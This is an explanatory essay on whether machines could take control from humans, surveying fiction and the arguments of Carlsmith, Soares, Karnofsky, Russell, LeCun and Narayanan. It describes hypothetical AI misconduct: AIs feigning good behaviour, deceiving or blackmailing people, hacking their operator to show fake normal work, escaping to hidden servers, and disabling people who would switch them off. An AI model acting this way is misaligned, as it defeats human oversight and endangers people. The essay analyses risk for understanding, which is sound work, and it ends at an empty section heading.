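# Could robots come to rule humans, and would the progress they bring be worth the risk?

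## What it would mean for robots to rule humans

A robot takeover is a hypothetical event in which machines gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A robot is any machine that senses and acts in the physical world, whether it looks like a person or a forklift, and the software that controls it may run on a computer somewhere else. The idea of a takeover began in fiction, and mathematicians and engineers have discussed it since the early years of the computer. It raises the questions of whether machines could come to rule people, or kill some or all of them, and whether the wealth, health and leisure that robots could bring would be worth the risk.

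### From Čapek to Skynet

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.*, which appeared in Prague in 1920. The Czech *robota* means the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. In the play, an island factory makes artificial workers out of synthetic organic matter, so they are flesh rather than metal. They are cheap, industry worldwide comes to depend on them, and human births decline. Then the robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

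Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, raised the same prospect in a 1951 talk. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen one another's wits, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. In a radio broadcast that year, he said people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Historians still disagree about how much he was joking.

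Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), took the danger seriously. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and must therefore stay under their control. His counter-example was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy from the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener also worried that a fast machine may finish its work before anyone understands what it is doing, so that a person with a hand on the switch does not learn in time that they ought to use it. Turing's remedy therefore works only if whoever controls the power finds out about the problem early enough.

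The version that most people know is James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984). EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* notes that it came out when computers were spreading and President Reagan was promoting a defence against nuclear missiles. The film's villain is Skynet, an artificial intelligence that runs the American defence network. In the fourth draft of the screenplay, hosted on the website Movie script stuff, a soldier from the future explains that the military connected the computer to everything and trusted it to run everything. It grew intelligent, saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. It started a nuclear war, after which automated factories built machines to hunt the survivors. The machines put most of them in camps to be killed and kept some alive to load the bodies. The terminator is a cyborg, made of living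 tissue over a metal frame, that Skynet sends back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the human resistance.

### What the film runs together

Skynet is a computer network and does not need a humanoid body. It does its greatest damage before its robots appear, using missiles that people had built and connected to it. Real systems also differ in whether they have bodies. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) separate classical robots, such as factory arms, which have bodies but very little judgement, from software such as virtual assistants, which can reason but has no body. They use the term embodied AI for systems that combine the two, such as driverless cars. Whether robots could rule people therefore depends partly on software that can plan and partly on machines that can carry out the plan. Welding arms in a factory threaten nobody unless something directs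 them, and planning software without a body would have to work through people or existing machines.

The film also shows a sudden revolt, but people can lose control more gradually. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine the people who oversee them, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. In the passive kind, people rely on AI for one decision after another until they no longer have much say. Wiener illustrated how this can happen with the example of a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman. The philosopher must often have steered his master's decisions, even though the master still gave the orders. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient,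 but Wiener thought that nobody could have both in full.

People may agree to every step of a slow loss of control like this and still reach an outcome that none of them wanted. It seems right to call that a takeover if they want to take control back and find that they cannot. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then to attain them reliably. On that definition, people can also lose control without any machine gaining it, which the word "takeover" does not cover. If AI systems threw the food supply into disastrous disorder, for instance, people would lose control of something they care about a great deal, but nothing would be ruling them.

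Bengio and colleagues write in their survey that an AI system might undermine human control either because it has aims that nobody intended or because a person designed or told it to. Popular writing often treats the two as the same. In Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, Tamlyn Hunt answers yes, citing the drones and targeting programs used in current wars. Those weapons serve the armies that deploy them, unlike Skynet in the Terminator films, which turned on the army that owned it.

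The serious arguments that machines could come to rule humans do not depend on machines being aware of anything. Skynet's self-awareness in the Terminator sequels is therefore not essential to the risk. Bengio and colleagues, for example, define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and they leave open whether the system has any experience. A chess program defends its king without being afraid of losing. Here, a machine "acts for itself" only in the sense that it works towards an end that no person meant it to have.

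### The basic terms, and the machines of late 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, whereas a simpler chatbot only answers. For example, an agent asked to arrange a weekend in Lisbon will, with the right permissions, compare hotel prices, book a room, pay for it and put the dates in a calendar.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. It keeps making bottles until the unsold stock bankrupts him. The factory has done what the program specified, but the program left out something the owner took for granted. Wiener therefore warned that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

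Misalignment can also arise when the instruction is sound but the machine learns the wrong goal from it. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved it, the agent still went to the old spot. Its training score could not have revealed the fault, because until then going to that spot had always meant reaching the coin. The failure was harmless, but it shows why good behaviour in training is incomplete evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere.

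Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI able to do the cognitive work that people do. A single AGI could do any desk job in an office, from payroll to legal work, about as well as the person who does it now. A superintelligence would be far better than people at nearly all such work. The best human chess players no longer have a chance against the chess program on an ordinary phone, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in medicine, engineering, military planning and persuasion. Both terms describe what a system can do, not what it aims at, so a superintelligence could in principle be perfectly obedient.

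As of December 2026 nobody has built a superintelligence, though AI software has improved quickly. The strongest systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported only that agents reliably completed some tasks of about half an hour. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, where the notable result a year earlier was a gold-medal score on questions from a school competition. Robot bodies have improved more slowly. Perlo and colleagues reported in 2025 that robots were delivering packages and patrolling public spaces, that some had completed half-marathons, and that others could unpack groceries with little prior context. They also reported that robots trained in simulation still often fail to act as intended in a real room. Manufacturers also build far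 fewer humanoid robots than cars.

### Four outcomes

"Robots ruling humans" can refer to at least four different outcomes, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The first is extinction. *R.U.R.* comes close to it, with only one man left alive. Extinction is the clearest case of what philosophers call an existential catastrophe, meaning either the end of humanity or a permanent loss of its prospects.

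Destroying even a very large part of humanity is a different outcome, because the survivors may recover. A machine could cause it without any ambition to rule. Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe everyone out. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Millions would be dead, and machines might not govern the survivors.

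Subjugation means that people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. Chin and colleagues summarise three forms that the philosopher Adam Bales has described. AI systems might actively exercise power over people, which Bales calls domination. They might undermine people's power to get the things they want. Or they might come to play the key part in determining humanity's future, as adults do in a child's. People in this last case could be comfortable, unlike those in the film's camps. Permanent subjugation would also count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost its prospects even though people survived.

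The last possibility is rule by the people who own the robots. The robots do exactly what their owners want, and everyone else loses control. In the account given by Perlo and colleagues, employers with capable robots need workers less and have less reason to respond to their needs, customers grow dependent on the owners for goods and services, and at the extreme the machines might help in a coup. Humans would still be in charge, so this is not strictly a takeover. It is included here because the result for most people could be much the same as subjugation, and because it needs a very different remedy. Making every AI system perfectly obedient would eliminate misalignment but would not stop an owner from giving bad orders, and it might even help the owner, since the machines would not refuse.

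*The Terminator* combines these outcomes. Skynet aims for human extinction, destroys a large part of humanity, and subjugates the prisoners it puts to work. But it doesn't achieve a takeover, defined as lasting control, because the resistance wins.

### Two questions

Whether any of this could happen is an empirical question, and according to Bengio and colleagues, experts are deeply divided on it. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and how much access people will give them. Evidence can help settle all three questions, though it may be slow to arrive.

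Whether the risk is worth taking is a question about what people value and what they have the right to do to one another. Suppose a surgeon tells two patients that an operation carries a 2% risk of death. One accepts because they can hardly walk for pain, while the other, who has a mild ache, declines. They agree about the risk, and neither has made a mistake. Similarly, someone may think a machine takeover quite possible and still want to go ahead, because machines might end diseases and poverty that are killing people now. Someone else may think a takeover very unlikely and still refuse, because extinction can't be undone, or because nobody has the right to risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. The surgery doesn't raise that last objection, because each patient risks only their own life.

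The questions are related, because weighing the gains against the danger requires some estimate of the danger. It matters which of the four outcomes the estimate is for, because accepting a 2% chance of extinction is very different from accepting a 2% chance of rule by the owners of robots. But even an exact probability is not enough by itself to decide whether to proceed.

There are other answers besides "go ahead" and "refuse." Wiener accepted the scientist's creed that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but he denied that this justified what he called the naive assumption that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better.

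## The view that a machine takeover is a live possibility

Wiener's worry about the purposes people put into machines has since become a more explicit argument. Its premises are that people will build AI agents that can plan and act in the world, and that some will pursue aims nobody intended. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so an agent with a large enough advantage over people could take the resources and prevent the interruption. People who have assessed these claims one at a time have put the probability of a takeover anywhere from far below 1% to near certainty, depending on which claims they doubt and by how much.

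### The argument from instrumental goals

The least controversial claim is that people will build capable agents. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares now leads, notes that the leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do. Customers also have reason to pay for AI that can plan, because a program that runs a warehouse for a month is worth more to its owner than one that answers questions about warehouses.

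Agents like this may well be misaligned, because nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model's output scores well. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes training as a search over systems that perform well by some measurable standard, but whose objectives the developers neither directly control nor understand. Different aims can produce the same good score, as they did for the agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place.

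The next claim concerns instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help with almost any further aim. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012. Suppose a shipping company tells an agent to maximise its profits over the next ten years. The agent would earn nothing more if someone switched it off in year two, and profits would also suffer if someone gave it a different aim. More money, more computing power and wider access to the company's systems would help. The instruction mentions none of this, but an agent that plans well enough over ten years could work it out. The same would hold if the aim were to cure malaria or to calculate digits of pi, so the argument doesn't depend on knowing what the unintended aim will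 be.

This argument doesn't require the agent to hate anyone. Carlsmith notes that harming people could be useful to a system if they threaten its pursuit of its objectives or compete with it for resources. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that catastrophe needs neither hostility nor consciousness, but point out that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. A superb translation program that handles one sentence at a time has no plan that power could advance.

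Carlsmith therefore restricts the argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to represent how gaining or losing power over people would affect their plans. If people lost control of such systems, the damage would differ in kind from an industrial accident such as contamination from a nuclear plant, because the systems could actively resist attempts to repair it.

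### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, turned this argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building systems with the three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
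| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
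| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The second figure is below 100% because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do most of the work that seems to call for planning. The third is low partly because selecting hard against visible power-seeking during training might do much to prevent it, and testing should catch many faults before release. For the fourth, Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and make people more cautious. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent a failure of that size. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because he thinks people might still contain the problem after such a failure by recalling products, passing laws or banning some kinds of system.

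The result is sensitive to these inputs. In late 2026, with agents finishing a day's programming and solving famous problems in mathematics, it would be reasonable to put the first premise close to 100%. That alone raises the product from 5% to 8%. The third premise should probably rise too, because Carlsmith's estimate took into account that 50 years is a long time to make progress on controlling what AI systems aim at. Raising it from 40% to 60% as well brings the product to 12%. The fifth premise can change the result more than either of these. With the other five at Carlsmith's original values, setting the fifth to 5% gives 0.6%, and setting it to 95% gives 12%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs produced totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he warned readers to treat the numbers as very tentative.

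He has since raised his estimate. In May 2022 he put it above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written when he joined one of the leading AI developers, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology these companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. He added that no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence at a level of risk that a prudent civilisation would accept. The 2025 figure has no 2070 deadline and isn't tied to the six premises, so it doesn't quite update the same estimate, but it clearly points to a higher risk.

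### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes a much stronger claim. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book as arguing that losing control is "the default outcome of building superhuman AI". That claim is conditional on somebody building it, whereas Carlsmith's 5% also accounts for the chance that nobody manages to by 2070, so the two positions are slightly closer than they look.

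Soares's earlier *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* allows a fairer comparison, because it puts numbers on a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument. The premises are that the systems become feasible by 2070, that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to use, and that the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe. Soares gave these 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%. Carlsmith gave 65%, 35% and 20%. If the systems do become feasible by then, Soares's figures imply a 90% chance of catastrophe and Carlsmith's imply 7%. So they disagree mostly about alignment and about what misaligned systems would do.

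The book's central point on alignment is that developers grow AI systems rather than designing them part by part, and that growing a system for a purpose doesn't reliably give it that purpose. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares compared this to human evolution. Our ancestors evolved a liking for sweet and fatty food that led them to eat healthily, but new technology has since produced foods like Oreos, which people enjoy even though they're unhealthy. He expects an AI's helpfulness to diverge from its makers' wishes in much the same way once it has options that it never had in training.

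Carlsmith doesn't think evolution is especially strong evidence here, because developers can watch for this problem and change the training when it appears, which natural selection could not do. Soares replies, in effect, that things can go wrong even if alignment isn't extraordinarily difficult. After the first sufficiently capable system is built, someone may release an unsafe one, through incompetence or competitive pressure, before alignment is solved. He also doubts it will help much that dangerous systems may look dangerous. In one of his imagined cases, engineers find a system drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans no longer show up in their tests, and carry on.

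*The Problem* adds that most possible goals for a superintelligence would be very bad for people. This may be true, but it proves less than it seems to, because training doesn't pick goals at random. Most published novels make sense even though most possible novels are gibberish. The danger depends on how far training misses its target and whether a near miss is good enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would miss by enough to kill us. The food analogy illustrates how that could happen but doesn't show that it nearly always would.

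Soares thinks few AI systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because a modest improvement in the quality of thinking can greatly increase what it achieves. He says he could get a lot done with 100,000 hours of trained engineers' time, but could not do the same with a million hours of six-year-olds' time. AI development might therefore skip the range in which failures are severe but survivable. If a warning did come, he expects people would waste it, as he thinks they wasted the coronavirus pandemic as a warning about future pandemics.

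Carlsmith expects developers to spend years working with moderately capable systems, releasing them in limited settings, seeing what goes wrong and taking powers away. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he thinks research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres would be quite imaginable. He cites the reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, far smaller disasters that still set back nuclear power. Soares agrees that such an event might be enough to prompt this response, but thinks it requires too narrow a set of conditions to be likely. So far agents have improved in steps, which has given developers some of the practice Carlsmith expected. But the steps have come quickly, and nobody has yet seen how agents beyond human ability behave.

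Lawfare's review of the book calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. These questions correspond closely to the premises that Yudkowsky and Soares hold more firmly than Carlsmith does. Replacing only Carlsmith's figures for the third and fifth of his six premises with Soares's (90% and 95%) raises the overall probability from 5% to 27%. Someone who finds Carlsmith's doubts about those two premises reasonable can therefore accept nearly everything else in the book without being nearly certain of its conclusion.

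### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Both sides of that exchange focus mostly on systems that are smarter than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that machines no smarter than humans could also defeat us, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside why they would attack and asks what would happen if they did.

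The argument rests on the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever has the computers to train one can afterwards use them to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running it takes about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could therefore run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do whatever a skilled person can do from a computer at home. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

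These inputs are rough, but even if running a copy cost ten times as much, there would be 30 million copies at the start, many times the size of any army. The trend also supports Karnofsky's conclusion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. At that rate, the difference between starting with 30 million copies and starting with 300 million would soon matter little.

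Karnofsky doubts that people could stop the machines by switching off their servers, though he agrees that this would make things harder for them. In his scenario, the machines behave well while companies install them throughout the economy, much as a discontented population avoids isolated, hopeless attacks on its government. Meanwhile, they look for a place where nobody can shut them down. They might pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting property and servers in those people's names. They might also break into the systems of the company that runs them, so that its managers see ordinary work on their screens while the machines do something else. Once they had a secure base, they could earn money, do weapons research and have factories build robots and military equipment. Robots come late in this sequence, and people might build many of them without knowing whom they would serve.

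Karnofsky thinks that making only a few copies of a human-level AI would not remove the danger. The world would then be full of computers that could run such an AI but weren't doing so, and a single system that escaped could copy itself onto rented or stolen machines with little competition.

The argument depends heavily on coordination, because three hundred million copies doing separate jobs for separate employers would become an opponent only if they acted together. Karnofsky mostly assumes that they would, and notes that they could open email accounts and write to one another. Copies of a single model might well share an unintended aim, since they had the same training, but it is less clear that models from rival companies would. Karnofsky responds to people who hope for a balance of power that AIs on all sides might combine against humans. If only some systems were misaligned, the others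 could be searching for the hidden servers. The conflict would then be between one group of machines and another group working with people, and the total number of AIs would be a poor guide to who would win.

### Does multiplying the premises give the wrong answer?

Soares also argues that Carlsmith's method biases his 5% estimate downwards. People who try to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Almost regardless of the subject, the product of n steps then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. The steps are also likely to share causes, so if the first few come true, the rest probably become more likely. People often fail to raise their later estimates enough to reflect this.

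Carlsmith knew of the problem, and he noted that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, so the product is a lower bound. His three-premise version also gives about 5%, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept the two sets of numbers consistent. His better reply is that some predictions do have many parts. For example, someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should multiply the probabilities.

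The same method can be used to estimate the chance of survival. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which are not his own estimates, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that people might survive without all three. That is fair, and the same objection applies to his own list, since a takeover might happen without every condition on it.

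There is a little evidence on the size of the effect. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to assess Carlsmith's six premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that their median answers multiply to about 0.2%, whereas their median overall estimate was 1%. Soares would predict a gap in this direction. But the product of a group's median answers can differ from its median overall estimate even if every forecaster reasons perfectly, so some of the fivefold difference may come from using medians.

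Other biases could push an estimate up. Carlsmith admits that the scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and that predictions of this kind are usually wrong. He also discusses it mostly with people who already worry about it, and they may all be overlooking the same reasons for doubt.

Multiplication doesn't explain the whole dispute. When Soares tried both versions himself, his quick figures came to 69% for the six premises and 77% for the three, a difference of eight percentage points. Replacing his figures with Carlsmith's changes the result by more than sixty points.

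### The missing physical route

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that writers mostly describe the risk of extinction in vague and abstract terms and seldom explain, step by step, how AI systems would get from their current abilities to being able to destroy humanity. The fifth premise in Carlsmith's list covers almost all of those steps.

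In Soares's takeover scenario, a sufficiently capable AI designs microscopic machines, hires people over the internet to make the first components, and lets the machines spread unnoticed until they are in everyone's bloodstream and can kill everyone at once. He cites living cells, which already build complicated molecular machinery, as evidence that such machines are possible, and he believes the only real obstacle is thinking well enough to design them.

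That last point is doubtful. New technologies usually work badly at first and improve through trials. Carlsmith gives the example of aeroplanes, which could fly only a few hundred feet in 1903. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but they think fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, will speed up much less than mathematics or computer science. A machine that had to run years of experiments would need laboratories and would give people more chances to notice what it was doing. Carlsmith also finds it harder to describe how one system could overpower the world without nanotechnology, biotechnology and nearly unlimited hacking. Soares thinks those abilities are easily sufficient and sees no reason to leave them out.

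Vagueness about how a takeover would happen can be reasonably defended. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't say which moves will beat them, but can be quite sure of losing. *The Problem* likewise accepts that nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, but denies that this is grounds for optimism. Some authors, such as Sienicki and Sienicki, also leave out details to avoid publishing instructions for causing harm. But a chess program starts with a full set of pieces, while an AI system would have to acquire most of what it needed from people who might notice. Vague accounts leave open how easily it could do so.

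The gap matters most for extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in widely separated places and in very different circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone arguing that machines could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, and evidence for one step doesn't necessarily support the next. Subjugation takes less explaining, because machines that controlled the main weapons, factories and communications could decide humanity's future without finding every person. Karnofsky's scenario comes closer to explaining how they might get that control than how they would kill everyone.

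## The view that robots will not take over

Few sceptics say that a takeover is impossible. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford University, has argued that AI may already amount to something like AGI. Yet in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that extinction by AI is like aliens landing tomorrow, something he can't rule out but sees no reason to worry about. The comparison is a little unfair, since billions of dollars are being spent on developing AI. Kaplan blames films for the fear, and Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* adds that technology companies have exploited old stories about intelligent machines to set the terms of the debate. Both may be right about why the idea grips people, but it could still be true.

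Some sceptics say that machines would have no drive to dominate, or that ordinary institutions will keep them under control. Either claim, if sound, should hold even for very capable machines. Others point out that robots are clumsy, or that machines need people to keep them running. These are reasons to think a takeover isn't near, and they weaken as robots improve.

### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

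Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, made the evolutionary argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and say that it does not supply the goal. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. Among our primate ancestors, who were often violent, intelligence also helped individuals gain status and reproduce, so we tend to assume that anything clever will want to be in charge. AI systems have no such evolutionary history, and Zador and LeCun conclude that even armies of superintelligent robots would remain under human command. This conclusion comes close to denying that an accidental takeover is possible.

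Zador and LeCun find some support for their view in other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Males and females belong to the same intelligent species, so intelligence can't explain the difference. They suggest testosterone explains it better.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in the comments under LeCun's post about the article. He argued that a machine can turn on people without any drive to dominate, and described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it fetches the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the person intervenes is *p*. The robot's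 expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better however small *p* is, and the calculation doesn't depend on hatred, ambition or fear of death.

Zador objected that real people would retaliate. If an attack carries a chance *r* that other people stop the robot, pressing the button is worth 1 − *r*, and the robot should press it only when *r* is smaller than *p*, the chance that the person intervenes. If *p* is 1% and *r* is 20%, attacking would be foolish. Russell answered that his conclusion held for the problem as he had defined it, and that changing the problem didn't refute it. Both were right, because the coffee robot proves that a machine can behave harmfully without wanting to dominate, but not that real machines would gain from it. Zador's objection gets weaker as machines become more powerful or harder to catch, because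 *r* falls.

Zador added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. People would survive, but they might well be subjugated.

LeCun's own reply was mostly about design. He argued that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that nobody would be stupid enough to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, any more than they would build cars without brakes. In Russell's example, he said, a penalty larger than *p* for harming the person would remove the reason to press the button. If a new problem appeared, designers could add another term to the machine's objective, which LeCun thought much easier than correcting people through education and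 law. If everything else failed, he expected a second machine built only to stop the first to win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Russell replied that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, and cited social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun noted that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took that as proof of his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of people finding and fixing a fault. The argument had largely moved from evolution to whether people will always get the chance to fix such faults. Facebook's software, unlike the machines Russell feared, had no way to stop anyone from changing it.

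Two parts of the sceptics' case look weaker now than in 2019. LeCun said then that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies in the real world. AI agents now choose their own steps through a day's programming or more. Their aims also come mostly from training, not from a list of objectives that developers can extend. Some of what they learn comes from the writing of humans, who, unlike AI, evolved. Mounk mentions the suggestion that AI systems may pick up ideas about taking over the world from science fiction in their training data.

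Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the exchange and later led the *International AI Safety Report*, wondered whether LeCun and Zador were simply satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem when Russell was not. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, a later commentary, argues that the participants should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power would be a machine's best strategy, or that a machine would learn to seek it. That seems right. Elephants show that intelligent creatures can live without dominating one another, and the coffee robot shows that a machine without instincts can still have a reason to attack, but we can't tell from either example which kind of agent training will produce.

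### Slow adoption and ordinary control

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society profoundly, as electricity and the internet did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they reject treating AI like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the argument more simply. An AI model does good or harm when somebody puts it to use. Before that can happen, developers must turn the model's abilities into a product, people must learn to use it, and organisations and laws often have to change. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene, and a more capable model can't speed up lawmaking. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of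 not modernising it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In surveys of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically in 2025, once GPT-5 began choosing between models for users by default.

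Their separate argument about safety is that people can control AI systems without first making sure that the systems have the right aims. They think this doesn't look particularly hard or require any scientific breakthrough. Similarly, a bank doesn't need to know whether a cashier is honest if someone else counts the money every night and the cashier has no key to the vault.

They go further and call superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. In their view, human ability includes what people can do with tools such as AI. They expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where AI far outperforms people, and they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Research mathematics now looks like another task that resembles chess, since AI has solved problems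 that defeated generations of specialists. The predictions about elections and persuasion could still prove correct, but it has become harder to assume that such tasks will be few.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes all of this, including the claims that adoption will be slow and that control without alignment is enough. On forecasting, it argues that evolution did not select for the best possible forecasters, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this misses their point, because good forecasters owe their skill to data, training and tools rather than biology. They add that past a certain level more computation helps little, since much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

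A more damaging objection comes from *AI is not normal technology*, which accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it like earlier technologies. Gradual adoption is compatible with a takeover. The machines in Karnofsky's scenario could wait thirty years as easily as three. A longer period would give people more time to notice a problem, but they might also rely on AI for far more by the end. Many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also apply only to people who ask permission. A hospital waits for a regulator to approve a diagnostic program, but an AI agent stealing computing power would not seek approval. The bank's precautions also work only if the cashier can't alter the count, and a system that can break into other software might be able to alter it.

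Narayanan and Kapoor have since been fairly open about what could prove them wrong. The *Guide* denies that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the software. But a footnote concedes that their whole thesis might be wrong, and more likely so if self-improvement is achieved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework is correct unless and until such a discontinuity arrives. He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This fits a May 2025 essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor summarise in *At a glance* as saying that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

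The exception is no longer remote, because AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say they know what comes after the world they describe. They give reasons to expect people to stay in control for as far ahead as they think anyone can usefully plan, but they don't claim that a takeover could never happen.

### Robots that can sprint but fumble

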